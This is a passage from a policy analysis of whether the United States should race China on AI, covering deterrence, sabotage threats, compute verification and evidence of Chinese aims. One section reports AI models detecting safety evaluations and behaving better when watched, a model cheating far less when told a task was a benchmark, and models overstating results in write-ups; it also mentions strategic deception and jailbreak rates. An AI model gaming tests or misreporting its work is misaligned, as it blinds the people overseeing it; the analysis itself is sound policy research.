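| 1000 | 120 | 0.20 | 820 | 0.11 |

When the winner's advantage is 100, a tenth of the loss from losing control, a faster takeoff multiplies both losses by the same factor, so the break-even probability stays at 0.50. As takeoff gets faster, someone who puts the probability below 0.50 should become more willing to show restraint, and someone who puts it above 0.50 should become less willing. This may be why two people can draw opposite conclusions about China from the same forecast of rapid progress.

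The exact crossing point means little, since every input is invented. If a race added only 4 points of risk in a fast takeoff, H would be 60, and the crossing point would fall to about 33. (At that level T doubles from about 23 to 47, just as H doubles from 30 to 60.)

The table also leaves out the lost chance to learn China's type. For an official whose p is 0.5, knowing it for certain would be worth 15 in the slow case with a winner's advantage of 100, and 50 in the fast case, which would leave the least time to find out.

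### Nuclear weapons and the value of winning

Fearon's paper in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives the best reason to think the winner's advantage is smaller than racers suppose. China has nuclear weapons, and Fearon thinks even superintelligence would be unlikely to change the consequences of that.

Before 1945, a state had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy its enemy's cities. A state with nuclear missiles does not have to. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and American superiority has not stopped its weapons programme. Fearon compares conflicts between great powers before the bomb to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares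 more about the outcome.

To escape nuclear retaliation, a state with superintelligence would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads and destroy them at about the same time, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could fully rehearse. If it needed 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance of all of them working would be 37 percent. The rival could also use decoys to make the problem harder.

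A perfect missile shield would not be enough either. A rival could smuggle small bombs into the country, as traffickers do with drugs, or send them into ports on underwater drones. Fearon notes that Russia has been developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defence.

Some people reply that a superintelligence could do things nobody has imagined, such as controlling the minds of enemy commanders. Fearon answers that if we allow any power consistent with physics, no defence can work and the only sensible policy is to stop the research everywhere. Fearon adds that racing would not be sensible, because nobody could trust their own government with such powers. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That seems right, so Fearon's argument should lower our estimate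 of the winner's advantage, but not close to zero.

Fearon also allows for losses short of conquest. Better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon thinks the United States could protect its missiles by dispersing and hiding them, but adds that time to adjust would help. A fast takeoff would shorten that time. Submarines already at sea would remain hard to find, so a fast takeoff probably weakens Fearon's case more for conventional forces than for nuclear ones.

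Fearon says he has no considered view on the danger that AI systems themselves might pose. Nuclear weapons would not deter a misaligned superintelligence the way they deter Beijing. If Fearon is right about conquest and the danger of losing control of AI is large, then the top rows of the table apply, and a faster takeoff is a reason for more restraint.

### Threatening to sabotage the other side's AI

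In their 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), that they hope would make trust unnecessary. A state that saw its rival nearing a monopoly on superintelligence would sabotage the project. It could start by covertly spoiling training runs and, if that failed, move on to open cyberattacks or destroying data centres. Because each side would expect this, neither would try for a monopoly.

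The threat of sabotage is attractive because it works on both types of China. A greedy China would hold back because sabotage would deny it the prize, and a security seeker would know that it could stop an American bid for dominance. In the table's row with a winner's advantage of 400, an even chance of sabotage stopping a cheat in a fast takeoff would lower T from 340 to 180 and raise the break-even probability from 0.23 to 0.36. Washington would still have to add the chance that the sabotage started a war.

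*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites past sabotage of the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. These cases are not very reassuring, because Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and North Korea got its weapons anyway. The paper adds that an arrangement based on mutual threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see the other's AI projects and sabotage them.

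Mazarr doubts that either condition holds. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Nobody can say which advance should trigger an attack, so each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and a misreading could start a war. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might also be able to prevent the strike. Mazarr also thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which was stable because neither superpower could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side has to stay ready to strike first.

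A faster takeoff leaves less time to confirm a threat before acting. Suppose American intelligence needs three months to confirm that a Chinese project has broken away, and officials need another month to decide and act. In a two-year takeoff, sabotage could begin when the project was a sixth of the way through. In a three-month takeoff, the project would be finished before officials had decided. To be sure of stopping it in time, they would have to act on much weaker evidence, and so would more often attack a project that posed no threat.

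Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more favourable to deterrence, but they see another way it could fail. As AI improves computer security, covert sabotage may stop working. Each side could then threaten only missile strikes, a situation they regard as dangerously unstable.

Two alternatives depend less on acting at the right moment. Mazarr suggests that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while Washington invests in intelligence, keeps up in AI, and makes its data centres and infrastructure hard to cripple. Mazarr admits that the promises alone would not remove much distrust. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience and keeping American options open, without trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr's plan fits a gradual takeoff best, whereas Frelinger and Mueller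 intend theirs to help however AI develops. Hardening data centres is another measure with little downside whichever type China is, though it takes time.

### Who would strike first?

A state that expected to lose a race permanently might prefer to attack while it still could. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three ways this could happen and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

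Burdette and Demelash's finding suggests that the United States, because it is ahead, might be more likely to attack than China, though critics of racing mostly worry that China would attack an American project to stop it from succeeding. A state that already has AGI knows the technology works and may have better weapons because of it, while a state that is behind has to risk a war based on a forecast. An American government that mistook a security-seeking China for a greedy one would be more tempted to strike, so this danger belongs in H.

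*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of the paper, puts the odds of an attack highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first (quoted in the newsletter Import AI). These are nearly the same beliefs that make racing look necessary.

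People who want to warn governments about AI also face a dilemma. Leaders who learn how powerful it could become may grow more afraid of losing control of it, which could make even a greedy state hold back. But they may also decide they can't let a rival have it. It seems difficult to persuade them that AI is dangerous to whoever builds it without also persuading them that it would win a war.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it saw its rival's AI improving itself very quickly. A slow takeoff might never produce such a clear warning.

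### How fast AI is moving and how far ahead the United States is

A fast takeoff would most likely come from AI speeding up its own improvement by doing AI research. Companies have given mixed accounts of whether this has begun. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* Its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

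About seven weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). His statement may be compatible with the October account. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and such help could matter a great deal without changing the overall pace if each new advance was also harder to find. The October account deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it contains measurements.

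A test by the research group Epoch AI supports the more cautious account. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method. AI does not yet seem able to supply a laboratory's best ideas, even though it can write most of the code, but this was only one task and companies have released stronger models since.

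There is firmer evidence that the United States has far more computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch, November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The comparison covers only two sites, so it is a rough guide to national totals.

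If capacity at the Chinese site doubled every six months, it would take just under two years to reach the American site's present size, and the American site would have grown by then. A two-year lag in computing might matter little in a takeoff spread over ten years, but in one lasting a few months, China could not close the gap unless Chinese developers found much more efficient methods or stole the results. A large lead also gives Washington more time to test China with small bargains, because an early mistake would be less likely to let China get ahead.

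Forecasters disagree about when AI will match or surpass human experts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Two weeks after the November article, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

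These forecasts are mostly about when AI will reach human level, while takeoff is about what happens afterwards. A late arrival could still lead to a fast takeoff. Rendall and colleagues note that the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which gave a median of 5 percent for the risk of extinction, asked about both. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, which is later than most recent estimates. More than half also thought it at least as likely as not that technology would then develop over ten times faster within five years.

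An official can include this uncertainty by averaging the losses. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 20 percent, a figure Erdil gave for something slightly different, and the winner's advantage is 400, then H is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44 and T is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 340 = 116, so the break-even probability is 0.28. An official who started at 0.5 would need to see China keep two bargains that a greedy state keeps 60 percent of the time, or ten that it keeps 90 percent of the time. At six months each, two bargains would take a year and ten would take five years, longer than Patel thinks is left.

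## What can be verified, and how that changes the cost of trust

Small bargains can show what kind of state China is only if Washington can tell whether China is keeping them. Washington might want to check whether China is running large training projects, whether Chinese AI systems are safe, and what Chinese leaders intend. It can't observe intentions directly, but good checks on compliance make them matter less, because even a greedy state has little reason to cheat if it expects to get caught.

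Arms control has always relied on imperfect checks. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz testified about a new treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," he said, but he judged that the treaty's layers of checks would be enough. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) quotes him and notes that new ways of checking missiles had helped make the treaty possible.

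Governments could verify a jointly funded AI project today, much as they do other international institutions. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would remain hard to check even then. The pledge that Trump and Xi made in November 2026 to keep humans in charge of major military strikes belongs to this last group. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

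### Finding the chips

Checking for large training projects means finding all the data centres and learning what each one is doing. Both tasks start with hardware, because chips are easier to count than data or algorithms.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | New chips leaving factories, and many owners of old ones | Chips with unknown owners, and what any chip is doing | In part, but there is no international registry |
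| Satellite images | Large buildings with data-centre cooling | Small or disguised sites | Yes |
| Electricity records | Large loads that hardly vary | Sites with their own generators | Yes, if the other country's utilities cooperate |
| Records kept by chips | Which programs ran | Chips without the feature, and skilled tampering | In part |
| Network taps and power sensors | Work that does not match what the operator declared | Undeclared sites | Only as designs |
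| Inspectors | Extra or altered equipment at sites they can visit | Sites they don't know about | The method exists, but no AI agreement admits them |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything an insider knows | Small, loyal teams | They could start quickly |

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits, and three firms supply the fast memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Huawei's chips would be an exception unless Beijing cooperated.

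Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The rest include 1.12 million that it could attribute only to China. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would use less than 1 percent of that 1.12 million, so a count that covered 99 percent of them could still miss it. Beijing would face the same problem on a larger scale, since American companies own many more chips.

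Satellites can help find large data centres. One with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (the usual yardstick for AI hardware) draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers or chiller plants look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10,000-chip detection limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

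Electricity records have a similar limit. Unlike most businesses, an AI data centre uses nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines.

A state trying to hide a site would be harder to catch than these figures suggest. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could run 100,000 chips under the sea, but the cost would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than anything else. Hiding them in a disused mine or an ordinary-looking factory would be easier. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

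Whether a hidden site matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Proposed treaties cap a single training run at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. If each chip did 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly a third of an H100's peak, 10,000 hidden chips would break the strictest cap in about four days, a cap of 10²⁵ in 39 days, and the loosest in more than ten years. A strict cap is safer if everyone obeys it but much easier to break in secret. One draft treaty would monitor groups of as few as 16 chips, more than 600 times smaller than the sites satellites can reliably find.

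### Watching the data centres everyone knows about

A data centre that answers customers' questions could also train a forbidden model, and it would look much the same from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check, three using hardware and three using people.

The first is to have the chips keep records of what they run. Some leading chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, already support *confidential computing*, which lets someone learn the result of a computation without seeing its input data. But Harack (2026) warns in *AI Verification* that companies designed it for commercial purposes, not to resist a great power's hackers. New features built for verification would take several years to reach enough chips. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip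 without destroying it, so Beijing could not be sure that a checking feature in an American chip did nothing else.

A separate device on the network cables would avoid some of this difficulty. It could record a fingerprint of everything that passes between chips, to compare with what the operator declared. Because the device does not need the most advanced circuits, the two sides could build it together or test it thoroughly. Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that such devices might take only several months of focused work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for one but does not address undeclared computers.

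Power sensors could also catch a site that left work out of its declaration. Inspectors would rerun part of the declared work on computers they trusted, then check whether the declared work accounted for all the electricity the site had used. If it accounted for only 80 percent, the chips might have used the rest for something else. Baker and colleagues list predicting how much power a job should use among the unsolved problems, and expect cheats to be able to get around the hardware methods until research has advanced substantially.

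Methods that rely on people are closer to ready. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are simple and have precedents, and spying doesn't require the other side's permission. The chance of a leak depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person in a secret project had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it each year, the chance of at least one report in a year would be 92 percent with 500 people and 22 percent with 50. As AI does more of the work in AI research, a secret project will need fewer people, so these methods may become weaker just as they become more important.

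Several weak verification methods can be fairly strong together. If three independent methods each had a 30 percent chance of exposing cheating, there would be a 66 percent chance that at least one of them would expose it. With four methods, the chance would be 76 percent. But a government careful enough to fool one method would probably be better than average at fooling the others, so the true chances would be lower.

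### Would a secret project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could manage with imperfect tools because a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian AI. They are probably right that a project on the scale of today's largest would be hard to hide. But civilian AI also uses enormous data centres, so a government could run the forbidden project inside one it had declared. Satellites would not reveal this, so the other side would depend on chip records, network taps and inspectors, most of which are not ready.

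Better algorithms also reduce the hardware that a project needs. Suppose the number of chips needed for some dangerous ability falls by two-thirds each year. If it starts at 100,000, it falls to about 33,000 after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three. A project would become too small for satellites to find reliably after a little over two years. If the number started at a million, that would take a little over four years. Nobody knows which starting point is closer for superintelligence, and the rate of decline is also a guess, so both sides of this argument could be right for different periods. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of verification.

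Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers will be able to train one model across many small data centres. They still think governments could verify that declared sites of any size follow the rules, but they rely on satellites and intelligence to limit undeclared ones.

An agreement could also try to slow the decline by restricting research on algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check these restrictions, and acknowledges that such work could help people evade them. Checking them looks harder than counting chips, because a researcher can work on a new idea without a special building.

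### Why a willing state may be unable to prove its AI safe

Even if inspectors found every data centre, they would not know whether the AI inside was safe. An ideal rule might require developers to show good reasons to think a system is safe before building or releasing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training computation as a substitute, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to make the ideal rule easy to discuss. A state can comply with such a limit and still build a dangerous system.

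Models often recognise tests, which makes it harder to rely on the obvious alternative of testing the systems themselves. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese press account of that work, reports that in one test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models get better at spotting tests with each generation, which makes it harder to measure how often they break rules outside the laboratory.

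The laboratory Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when someone is evaluating them, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level in a few months.

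Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and similar real tasks where an agent had to respond to a warning or restriction. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its score, and misinforming it about what the test measured lowered its score.

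peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found something more worrying in a quick and tentative experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent of the time when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version. The two results may fit together, because that line hints at what the test measures as well as revealing that there is one.

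An agreement would be damaged if a dangerous system passed its tests by behaving well during them, or if a safe system failed because it misunderstood a test. Suppose inspectors think a Chinese system is as likely to be safe as not, and that safe systems pass their test 95 percent of the time. If unsafe systems pass 10 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the system is safe to 90 percent. If unsafe systems recognise the test and pass 80 percent of the time, that probability rises only to 54 percent. A security-seeking China could then open its laboratories completely and still fail to reassure Washington.

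Deeper access would help, because outside evaluators can usually only question a model and read its answers. Harack suggests that confidential computing could let them examine training data and weights as well. But even developers, who have full access, miss problems. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as what it later found. For now, a government can learn more about how much computing its rival is using than about whether the resulting AI is safe.

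### Adding detection to the break-even rule

A government that can reverse its policy in time loses less than T by trusting a greedy rival. Let d be the chance that it catches the cheating in time, meaning early enough to return to a firm policy without lasting harm. Its expected loss is then (1 − d) × T. Let f be the chance that it wrongly accuses a security seeker and gives up on restraint. Since a false accusation starts the needless race anyway, restraint now saves only (1 − f) × H. The break-even probability becomes

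(1 − f) × H / ((1 − f) × H + (1 − d) × T).

In the earlier case, H was 120, T was 180 and the break-even probability was 0.40. A 70 percent chance of catching cheating in time cuts T to 54 and raises the break-even probability to 120/174, or 0.69. A 20 percent chance of a false accusation then cuts H to 96 and lowers the break-even probability to 96/150, or 0.64.

| Chance of catching cheating in time | Break-even with no false accusations | Break-even with a 20% chance of a false accusation |
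|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 35% | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.84 |

An official who thought China was as likely to be greedy as not would choose firmness if there were no verification, but restraint if the 70 percent system were in place, even without trusting China any more than before. In this example, false accusations do much less harm than missed cheating, though they might do more than the table shows if a collapsed agreement left the two governments angrier than if they had never signed one.

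The risk of detection may also deter a greedy state from cheating. With Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, a greedy state gets 1 from mutual restraint. If its rival would respond to detected cheating by racing, its expected payoff from cheating is 2 × (1 − d), where d is the chance of detection. Cheating is then the worse choice once d passes 50 percent. But if a successful cheat were worth 10, as it might be for a state that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance, d would have to exceed 90 percent. Whether verification is good enough therefore depends on how much a state could gain by cheating as well as on the quality of the tools.

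Governments can usually catch more cheats by treating weaker evidence as proof, but they will then accuse more innocent rivals. Suppose a more sensitive system caught 90 percent of cheating in time and falsely accused a security seeker half the time. Compared with the 70 percent system, it would save 0.2 × 180 = 36 against a greedy China and lose 0.3 × 120 = 36 against a security seeker, so it would be better only if p were above 0.50. A government should therefore prefer the more sensitive system if it expects cheating and the less sensitive one if it mostly trusts its rival.

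Alarms are also less reliable against a rival that is probably honest. If p is 0.20 and every greedy China cheats, then in 100 cases the 70 percent system would accuse China correctly 14 times and falsely 16 times. Washington would be wise to investigate further before abandoning the agreement, but that takes time.

### Catching cheating in time

Suppose inspectors discover 70 percent of cheating, but half the discoveries come after the rival has gained a lasting lead. Only the 35 percent found in time counts in the rule, so the break-even probability, allowing for false accusations, falls from 0.64 to 0.45. An official whose p was 0.5 would return to firmness, even though inspectors still found 70 percent of cheating.

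If inspectors visited a declared site every 90 days, the 39-day training run would have a 43 percent chance of overlapping with a visit, and a visit that did overlap would come, on average, when the run was half finished. The government would still have to confirm the violation, decide what to do and do it. Continuous monitoring would remove the wait between visits but not these later delays. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open how governments would respond. A fast takeoff would make each delay more dangerous.

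Governments could build part of the response into the hardware by making chips that need a new licence at regular intervals. A country that expelled the inspectors would then soon be unable to use its chips, without weeks of debate about whether to act. Licensing would also give whoever issued the licences great power over both economies, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. It would not stop a country from using hidden chips that lack the feature.

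The verification system also has to be ready in time. If governments had begun the five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues describe when the report came out in July 2025, that work would have ended in 2030. In April 2026, Harack was still urging them to begin.

### Inspection and espionage

The more a state reveals to prove that it is keeping an agreement, the more its rival learns. An inspector in an American laboratory might copy model weights or notice a new training method. A registry of data centres would help each side check on the other but would also give a government planning sabotage a list of targets. Harack and colleagues call this the *transparency-security tradeoff* and advise governments to keep AI data centres away from military sites, so that admitting inspectors to a data centre does not expose a military site.

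Another proposal would allow computations to be checked without revealing them. While a data centre works, its hardware produces *cryptographic commitments*, short codes that identify the data without disclosing it. Later the operator takes the data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. The codes show whether the data is the same, and a program that both sides have inspected checks whether the work broke any rules. Only the verdict leaves the neutral data centre. The inspecting country can also keep its tests secret, so that the other side cannot train a model just to pass them.

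Parts of this already work. The non-profit OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic have demonstrated that several organisations can inspect a program together and then run it on one another's private data. But those partners were cooperating, whereas a neutral data centre holding both countries' most valuable AI secrets would be an extraordinary target for their intelligence agencies.

The rule gives a rough idea of how much leakage a government should tolerate. With a 70 percent chance of catching cheating and a 20 percent chance of a false accusation, T is 54 and the break-even probability is 0.64. If inspections also leaked secrets to a greedy China, at a loss of 20 to the United States, T would be 74 and the break-even probability 0.56. The loss from leaks would have to reach 90, half of the original T, to bring the break-even probability back to 0.40. Advocates of racing who think the American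 lead rests on a few stealable ideas might expect a loss that large. Someone who thinks Chinese spies already have most of those ideas would expect a much smaller one.

Governments could protect secrets better by delaying the checks, for instance by examining a military system's computations months after it ran them. Harack and colleagues note that states would have to negotiate the length of this delay. A long delay might persuade generals in both countries to accept inspection, but it would also make inspectors more likely to discover a problem too late.

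Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study such compromises together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses lessons from past cooperation to explore what the two countries could check and the limits of those checks. Their governments could start by building prototypes of the network devices and attacking them. This would commit neither side to a limit on AI, and it would give both a better estimate of d and f before they had to rely on the devices.

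## What the evidence says about China's aims

Inspectors may one day check what Chinese data centres are doing, but for now US officials have to judge China's aims mostly from public evidence. That evidence is useful only if a greedy government would be more or less likely to produce it than one seeking security. Suppose 30 percent of greedy governments and 20 percent of security seekers would launch a national AI programme. A launch would then multiply the odds that China is greedy by 30/20, or 1.5, so an official who thought there was a 50 percent chance that China was greedy should raise that estimate to 60 percent. If both types were equally likely to launch one, the official should not change the estimate, however alarming the programme looked.

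Some evidence reveals more about Chinese beliefs than about Chinese motives. Even a greedy government may hold back if it fears misaligned AI, so it matters whether Chinese leaders think superintelligence is possible and whether people could control it. The Chinese state, companies and researchers often have different views on AI, and only the state can sign an agreement.

### The state wants AI throughout the economy

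The Chinese state cares a great deal about AI, but mostly as a way to modernise the economy. Its main policy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through manufacturing, science, health care and other fields, and Transformer points out that the text never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 commits the country only to exploring "development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would require, and The Wire China found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The China specialist Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), describes the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI will transform the economy but much less interested in AGI.

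Both types of China could have chosen this policy. A security seeker would have good economic reasons for it. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* notes that Chinese output per person is about a sixth of the American figure, and that around 300 million Chinese live on less than $8.30 a day. But a greedy state could use the same policy to seek power. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that Beijing is pursuing dominance through cheap models that anyone can download and that China can export as a tool of diplomacy. In the Brookings discussion, David Edelman, a former technology official in the Obama White House, compares this approach to China's rise in 5G networks, which left American security officials in despair about relying on foreign hardware.

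The state's wish for control is just as ambiguous. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want to be able to monitor and steer AI use at every level of the economy. A government afraid of its own people would want that whether or not it also sought control over people in other countries.

The adoption policy is better evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. If they expected superintelligence within a few years and thought it would bring dominance, they would probably be doing more to get there first, either to dominate or to avoid being dominated. They therefore probably don't expect it soon. That is only partly reassuring, because leaders who don't expect superintelligence also have little reason to fear it, and their restraint could end as soon as their forecast changes.

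China also lacks the means to race at full speed. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, puts American companies' share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70 percent and Chinese companies' share at around 10 percent. This makes it hard to tell from China's behavior whether it doesn't want to race or can't.

### Company leaders and superintelligence

Chinese executives are talking about AI more like Silicon Valley executives do. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* describes "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", a 23-minute speech that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave in Hangzhou in September 2025. In a 2025 piece of the same title, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) treats the speech as a challenge to the common view that China cares only about practical applications.

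*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, showing that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

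Executives' talk about AGI is weak evidence of the government's motives. They have investors to please, and Wu's speech pushed up Alibaba's share price. Private companies are also "outside the system", a Chinese phrase that The Ideas Letter explains, though they depend on officials for licences and credit. The authorities showed their power over such companies in 2020, when they suspended the share offering of Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate. Beijing could probably stop its companies from building AGI, so their talk shows that it has not yet decided to.

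Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can piggyback on American work on alignment and security. A developer who expects somebody else to solve alignment may believe AI is dangerous and still not slow down. If the Chinese government has the same attitude, it would act like a rival that isn't worried, even though its scientists write about the risks.

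Chinese spending looks modest beside American spending. Zhipu raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and share offering, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the announced AI spending of four American companies in 2026 at $650 billion. State-linked money is larger. Bank of China announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion), according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which is still less than a quarter of what the four American companies plan to spend in one year. But Chinese companies have less capital and can't buy as many advanced chips, so even a greedy China might have spent no more than this.

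American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has reported large-scale distillation by three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar reports. Chan, who also wrote the Brookings article on China's several races, thinks copying explains only part of the Chinese companies' success, because they also publish innovations of their own. Any company short of chips would be tempted to copy, whatever its government wanted. But copying suggests that a Chinese laboratory could stay close behind an American leader cheaply, which matters more for estimating the harm from misplaced trust than for estimating the probability that China is greedy.

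### Researchers, safety tests and rules

Chinese researchers express many of the same fears as Western ones. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by technical and policy leaders in both countries and found experts in each who worried about intelligence explosions and AI systems escaping human control.

Chinese institutions have since acted on AI risk as well as issuing statements about it. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), another Foreign Affairs article, describes tests that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab ran on 18 language models in July 2025. The lab found biological and chemical risks in most of the models, and signs that several would engage in strategic deception. That September the authorities published an updated safety framework that covers the possibility of AI replicating itself beyond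 human control.

The article still describes Chinese talk about risk as more widespread than action. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models did. Standard jailbreaks worked 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American systems. These results show carelessness about misuse, but they are much weaker evidence of how Chinese developers would handle a system that resisted their control.

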